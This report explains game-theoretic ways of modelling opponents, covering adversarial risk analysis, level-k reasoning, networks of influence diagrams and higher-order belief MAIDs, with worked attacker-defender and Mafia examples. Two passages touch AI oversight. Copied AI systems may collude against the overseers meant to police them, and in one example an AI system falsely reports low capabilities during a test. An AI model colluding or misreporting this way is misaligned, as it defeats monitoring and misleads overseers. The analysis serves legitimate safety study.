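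An outside modeller can often avoid taking sides. If someone edits only one running copy, the modeller can draw the twin's choice as a chance node that follows its old rule. If someone rewrites the source code before either copy starts, both rules change, so keeping the twin's old distribution gives the wrong answer. The first graph handles both cases, because rewriting the source code is an intervention on S.

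However, the modeller has to know how unedited twins reason to predict what they will do. MacDermott and colleagues consider this a practical question for AI systems because people can copy their code or weights. Some safety proposals have several systems police one another, in the hope that they will settle into mutual defection. Copies that reason evidentially or functionally might instead cooperate against their overseers. A modeller who allowed only best responses would rule out such cooperation in advance.

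## An adviser who assigns probabilities to an opponent's choice

A modeller who doubts that other agents play best responses can instead ask how likely each of their choices is. An adviser to one side often starts this way. In the parking example, the driver's adviser has to recommend whether to buy a ticket but doesn't advise the warden. The adviser therefore deliberately draws the warden's patrol as a chance node, and the hard part is finding its probabilities.

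### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) treated probabilities in games as a player's own degrees of belief. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, summarises their view as being that players should form probabilities for what the others will do and then maximise expected utility. No principle of rationality determines what those probabilities should be. Whether the others are rational and what they want are both empirical questions, so a player should use any evidence about how they behave. Players who follow this advice need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

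Suppose a driver thinks there is a 0.3 chance of a patrol on an ordinary day (numbers made up for this example). Going without a ticket then costs 6 on average and buying one costs 4, so the driver buys one.

John Harsanyi, who developed the standard theory of games with private information, disagreed in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that Kadane and Larkey ignore important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. If every driver believed there was a 0.3 chance of a patrol, they would all buy tickets, and a warden who knew this would stay indoors. A driver who thinks the warden is rational and well informed therefore has a reason not to hold that belief. Harsanyi added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they doubt one another's rationality.

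His objection is strongest when a game has a single equilibrium. The contest over retaliation has more than one, so an adviser cannot infer how likely an attack is from knowing only that both sides are rational. Kadane and Larkey can also accept an opponent's rationality as evidence when a player has reason to believe in it.

Their view does not justify keeping the patrol frequencies fixed when the fine doubles. The driver's probability of 0.3 is a belief about what the warden will do under the current fine, so the driver should reconsider it after hearing of a new fine.

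### Solving the opponent's problem

Adversarial risk analysis gives the adviser a procedure for rethinking the probabilities assigned to the opponent's choice. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out the framework, which grew out of work on counterterrorism and corporate competition. The opponent's choice is a chance node in the adviser's diagram, but the adviser computes its distribution from a second diagram, in which the same choice is a decision node.

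Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, present the method as a way to put Kadane and Larkey's approach into practice. For a defender who faces an attacker, the steps are:

1. Draw the attacker's problem as the defender understands it.
2. Put probability distributions on everything the defender doesn't know about it, such as the attacker's utilities and his estimates of success.
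3. Draw a value for each unknown, find the attacker's best choice, and repeat many times.
4. Use the share of draws in which each choice comes out best as its probability, and then choose the best defence.

If the attacker sees the defence d before choosing, the probability of an attack a is

p(a | d) = Pr(a maximises Ψ(d, ·))

Here Ψ(d, a) is the attacker's expected utility, which is random because the defender is unsure what he wants and believes.

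The defender may also be unsure how the attacker makes decisions. The attacker might look for an equilibrium, act out of habit or follow some other rule, and Banks and colleagues let the defender assign probabilities to these possibilities too. This partly answers Harsanyi, because the adviser can use the opponent's rationality as evidence without being certain of it.

Their main illustration is a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. Daphne values the book at $175 and wants to predict Apollo's bid. She believes that he expects her to bid a random fraction of her own value, and that the chance of this fraction being below p is p⁹. If Apollo takes her value to be $200, a bid of a beats hers with probability (a/200)⁹, so he does best to bid 90 per cent of what the book is worth to him. (The paper has him spread her value evenly between $100 and $200, which would not give 90 per cent.)

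Daphne thinks her opponent's value is between $140 and $200, most likely about $170, with a triangular distribution. His bid then lies between $126 and $180. The paper gives her best bid as $161.67, but its own distribution implies a best bid of about $156, which raises her expected profit from about $10.30 to $11.50.

A defender can also skip the second diagram and judge the probability of an attack directly, from knowledge and experience. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) treats this as an alternative to modelling the attacker's reasoning. She can also estimate the probability from past records. In an example not taken from the paper, she starts with a prior worth one month with an attack and one without, then sees attacks in eight of ten months, so her estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. Neither estimate shows how attacks would change if the defence did.

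### Protecting a site

In the next example, which uses invented numbers, a defender decides whether to protect a site. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 if the site is unprotected and 0.2 if it is protected. A successful attack raises the attacker's utility by 10 and lowers the defender's by 10. Protecting the site lowers the defender's utility by 5. Attacking lowers the attacker's utility by an amount the defender doesn't know, but she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

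The attacker sees the defence before he chooses. An attack on an unprotected site is worth 8 to him before costs, so he attacks if his cost is below 8, which has probability 0.8. He attacks a protected site only if his cost is below 2, which has probability 0.2. The defender's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 without protection and 5 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 5.4 with it, so she should protect the site.

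Suppose the site has never had protection and the adviser estimates an attack probability of 0.8 from the records. If the adviser uses the same probability for a protected site, the expected loss with protection is 5 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 6.6, and protection looks like a mistake. This calculation leaves out deterrence, because an attacker whose cost is between 2 and 8 would attack the site only if it were unprotected.

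An arrow from the defence to the attack, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, fixes this error. But those probabilities depend on how often attacks succeed. Suppose a new tool raises the success rate against protected sites from 0.2 to 0.5, and the attacker knows this. He now attacks a protected site if his cost is below 5.

| | Loss without protection | Loss with protection | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
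| Attack probability fixed at 0.8 | 6.4 | 6.6 | Don't protect |
| Attacker responds to the defence | 6.4 | 5.4 | Protect |
| New tool, old attack probabilities | 6.4 | 6.0 | Protect |
| New tool, attacker's problem solved again | 6.4 | 7.5 | Don't protect |

In the third row, the adviser has updated the success rate but not the attacker's response to it. The mechanism edge from the success rates to the attacker's decision rule is missing.

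Other changes don't affect the attack probabilities. If protection costs 7 instead of 5, the attacker behaves as before, because he sees the defence and doesn't care what it cost. The expected loss with protection rises to 7.4, and the adviser can recommend against it without solving the attacker's problem again.

The spread of the opponent's possible costs also affects the recommendation. An adviser who assumed the average cost of 5 would be certain that the opponent would attack an unprotected site and leave a protected one alone. If protection cost 6.5, this adviser would expect a loss of 8 without protection and 6.5 with it, and would recommend protection. An adviser who accounted for the full spread of costs would expect losses of 6.4 and 6.9 and recommend against it.

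The adviser may also suspect that the attacker ignores defences and attacks with probability 0.8. Protection is still worthwhile at the original price of 5, unless the adviser assigns a probability above five-sixths to the attacker behaving this way.

Harsanyi's theory gives the same answers when the attacker sees the defence. In that theory, each possible cost would be a "type" of attacker, known only to the attacker himself, and the defender's uniform distribution would be the prior over types. Banks and colleagues show that the two methods always agree in games with this order of moves, but can disagree when both sides choose at once.

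Adversarial risk analysis still relies on a fixed distribution, but places it on the attacker's costs instead of on the attacks. If the new tool also made attacks cheaper, the adviser would have to revise that distribution too. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) adds that the defender has to assume a form for the attacker's utility function before she can put probabilities on its details.

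With more moves, the same choice can be a decision node at one stage of the analysis and a chance node at another. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) models a defender who acts, an attacker who responds, and a defender who then acts again. The analyst first solves the defender's last choice. Both of the defender's choices are then chance nodes in the attacker's problem. Once the analyst knows the attacker's best response to each opening defence, the defender's first choice becomes a decision node.

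### One adversary in three graphs

Vonk and colleagues draw the same adversary in three kinds of graph. In their example, a country with strong or weak military capabilities sends an explicit or a vague warning, and the adversary then attacks or holds back.

```
Causal graph:         capabilities, warning and attack are chance nodes
Influence diagram:    the warning becomes a decision
MAID:                 the attack becomes a decision too
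```

The causal graph is suited to estimating, from past data, whether explicit warnings prevent attacks. A country's capabilities influence both its warning and whether it is attacked, so an analyst has to compare explicit and vague warnings from countries of equal strength. The influence diagram adds the country's utility, so an adviser can use it to recommend a warning. Only the MAID includes the adversary's utility.

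In the MAID, strong and weak capabilities are equally likely. The country's utility is 1 if there is no attack, 0 if it is attacked while strong, and −1 if it is attacked while weak. Vonk and colleagues examine one of the game's eight Nash equilibria, in which only strong countries send explicit warnings and the adversary attacks only weak countries, whatever the warning. A country that sends an explicit warning therefore has an expected utility of 1. If allies force every country to send one, the average utility is 0, because the adversary still attacks the weak countries.

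A chance node that follows the adversary's existing rule also gives 0. However, the adviser could not learn the whole rule from past records, because weak countries never send an explicit warning in this equilibrium.

Vonk and colleagues do not test how the three graphs handle a change in the adversary's incentives. Suppose, in an example not taken from their paper, that the adversary obtains a shield against retaliation and now does better by attacking than by holding back, even against a strong country. In the MAID, the adversary then always attacks, and the country's average utility falls from 0 to −0.5. An influence diagram that keeps the old attack probabilities still gives 0.

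The graphs also require different information. Vonk and colleagues point out that with a decision node, the analyst doesn't have to ask experts for the probability of an attack, because the analyst obtains it by solving the game. But the analyst then needs the adversary's utilities. Adversarial risk analysis is designed for analysts who know these only roughly.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The attacker at the site could see the defence, so the defender didn't need to know what he believed about her. Now suppose the protection is hidden and costs 3 (this report's own numbers). If the probability of an attack is a, the defender expects to lose 8a without protection and 3 + 2a with it, so she should protect the site if a is above 0.5.

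An attacker who expects no protection attacks with probability 0.8, so the defender should protect. If the attacker has followed this reasoning, he expects protection and attacks with probability 0.2, so the defender should not protect. If he has followed that step too, he expects no protection, so the defender should protect, and each further step reverses the advice again.

Nash equilibrium ends the regress by requiring each side's beliefs to match what the other does. Here the defender protects with probability 0.5 and the attacker attacks with probability 0.5, so the defender's expected loss is 4 whether or not she protects.

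Level-k models end the regress of players reasoning about each other's reasoning by assuming that people reason only a certain number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite studies in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. An adviser with such evidence about a particular opponent has a reason to stop at a particular step.

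Banks and colleagues prefer to continue until the adviser has no more information about what the other side believes, and then use a distribution that favours no belief over another. If the attacker is equally likely to hold any belief from "certainly unprotected" to "certainly protected", he attacks with probability 0.5 on average. The defender is again indifferent, but now because her adviser knows nothing about the attacker's beliefs. Evidence that he leans towards thinking the target protected or unprotected would determine her choice.

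The regress doesn't always matter. At the original price of 5, hidden protection is worthwhile only if the probability of attack is above 5/6 (about 0.83). Even an attacker who is certain the site is unprotected attacks with probability 0.8, so the defender should leave it unprotected whatever he believes about her.

### Diagrams inside diagrams

Several formalisms include one agent's model of another in the graph. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes the basic step of solving an influence diagram for the other agent and using the resulting decision rules as distributions in a Bayesian network. The paper assumes that the other agent acts rationally.

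*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) allows for several models of the same agent. Each node of the network is a whole MAID that represents one way an agent might see the situation and decide. The network also records how likely each agent thinks it is that another agent uses a given model.

In one example, Alice and Bob manage opposing baseball teams. Alice can tell a runner to try to steal a base, and Bob can call for a pitch that makes stealing riskier. Experts have publicly advised both of them to act, and a manager who follows the advice can blame the experts if it goes wrong. Bob thinks that Alice will follow the advice with probability 0.7 and otherwise play a best response to what she believes about him. Alice thinks the same about Bob.

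If Alice plays a best response, she has to consider that Bob may be playing a best response to her, so their models refer to each other in a cycle. Gal and Pfeffer keep the cycle in the network and solve it by finding an equilibrium. They represent an agent's best strategy separately from what the agent actually does, so Alice can know the best choice and still follow the experts.

Doubt about an opponent's reasoning can make an adviser's task easier. In the example with hidden protection, suppose the attacker has orders to attack, and the defender thinks he will obey them with probability 0.7 and otherwise decide for himself (the numbers are this report's own). Even if an attacker deciding for himself were sure that the site was protected, he would still attack with probability 0.2, so the overall probability of an attack would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The defender should therefore protect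 the site, however many steps of reasoning the attacker follows.

Networks of influence diagrams can represent the same situations as Harsanyi's games with types, but the game can be exponentially larger than the equivalent network. Gal and Pfeffer used a network to play rock-paper-scissors, and it beat the top programs from a competition without knowing their strategies in advance.

Interactive dynamic influence diagrams, which Hammond and colleagues list among the related formalisms, also model decisions over time. An agent has several candidate models of another agent, solves each one to predict the other agent's next action, and gives more weight to the models that predict well.

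Suppose the defender of the original site, where protection is visible and costs 5, considers two models of the attacker (own numbers). A calculating attacker draws a new cost each month and attacks a protected site with probability 0.2. A determined attacker attacks with probability 0.8 whatever the defence. The defender gives the models equal weight at first and protects the site. After an attack in the first month, the weight of the determined model rises to 0.8. Protection is still just worthwhile, because her expected loss is 6.36 with it and 6.4 without it. After a second attack, the weight rises to 0.94 and the expected loss with protection to 6.53. She should then stop protecting the site because, although protection still blocks most attacks, she no longer expects it to deter many.

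The attack is always a chance node in the defender's diagram. Its distribution changes as she learns, even if the attacker has followed the same rule all along. Hammond and colleagues note that none of these formalisms includes rigorous causal reasoning.

### Players who disagree about the game

An opponent may be wrong about which game it is playing. In a standard MAID, all the agents know the graph and its probabilities, and know that the others know them. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop this assumption by giving each agent beliefs about which MAID is correct and about what the other agents believe.

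In the running example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and the human can see which. The human gains 1 from deploying an honest system, loses 5 from deploying a dishonest one, and gets 0 from not deploying. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The system should therefore tell the truth.

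But the system believes it is in a test for dangerous capabilities. It thinks the human cannot see its capabilities and wants to deploy it only if they are low. It also thinks the human sees the test the same way. So it always reports low capabilities. When they are high, the human notices the lie and doesn't deploy it. The system expects a utility of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average (own calculation).

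These two policies are not an equilibrium of either the real game or the imagined one. An adviser who solved only the real game would predict honest reports and be wrong whenever the capabilities were high. To predict the reports, the adviser has to solve the game the system thinks it is playing. If somebody tells the system what the test is really for, the adviser has to solve the problem again.

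Harsanyi's usual method cannot represent this example because it derives everyone's beliefs from one shared prior, which each player updates on private information. The system gives the real game zero probability, so a shared prior would have to do the same, but the human is certain that this game is the real one. Vonk and colleagues also describe games in which agents have private beliefs about the causal graph. Their definition includes beliefs about other agents' beliefs, but no higher levels.

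Foxabbott and colleagues can represent an endless series of beliefs with two models. The first model describes the real game, in which the human believes the first model and the system believes the second. The second model describes the imagined game, in which both believe the second model.

They prove that a Nash equilibrium exists under standard conditions, including finitely many models and agents that remember what they knew and did. But they consider this kind of equilibrium too weak. The human is certain that the imagined game is not the real one, so any plan for it, even choosing at random, counts as a best response. The system, however, thinks the two of them are playing that game and that the human is rational, so it has no reason to expect random choices.

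Foxabbott and colleagues therefore define a version with a limited depth of beliefs. Each chain of beliefs ends with an agent that models the others as chance nodes, treating their policies as a fixed part of its environment. This agent's best response becomes the fixed policy for the level above, and so on up to the actual players. The best responses at higher levels depend on the policies the modeller chooses for the lowest level, as in level-k models.

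### Claims in a game of Mafia

Deception raises the same question about what causes another player's behaviour. In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest try to vote them out. One player, the Detective, can secretly learn whether another player is in the mafia. Any player may claim to be the Detective, truthfully or not.

*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of interpreting such a claim. A player who reasons from associations may have noticed that people who confidently claim a powerful role usually have it, and will trust the next person who claims one. A player who reasons causally recognises that a claim doesn't change anyone's role, and asks which roles would give someone a reason to make it. A mafia member may claim to be the Detective to avoid suspicion, and an ordinary townsperson may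 do so to protect the real Detective.

Fritzen and colleagues propose a graph that marks which facts each player can investigate, change or misrepresent, and a search method that assumes opponents pursue their own goals. They do not test whether a causal reasoner plays better than an associative one, leaving that to future work. They warn that the search grows exponentially with the number of players and actions.

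A small calculation with our own illustrative numbers shows what such a test could detect. Suppose that in past games the real Detective made a claim half the time, one of two mafia members made a false claim in a tenth of games, and nobody else made any. Five in six claims were then true. If the group starts to trust every claim, the mafia has more reason to lie. If the mafia lied so often that only half of all claims were true, a player who still relied on the old records would trust too many of them. A useful experiment would therefore let the mafia learn how the group treats claims, and compare the two kinds of player before and after the mafia adapts.
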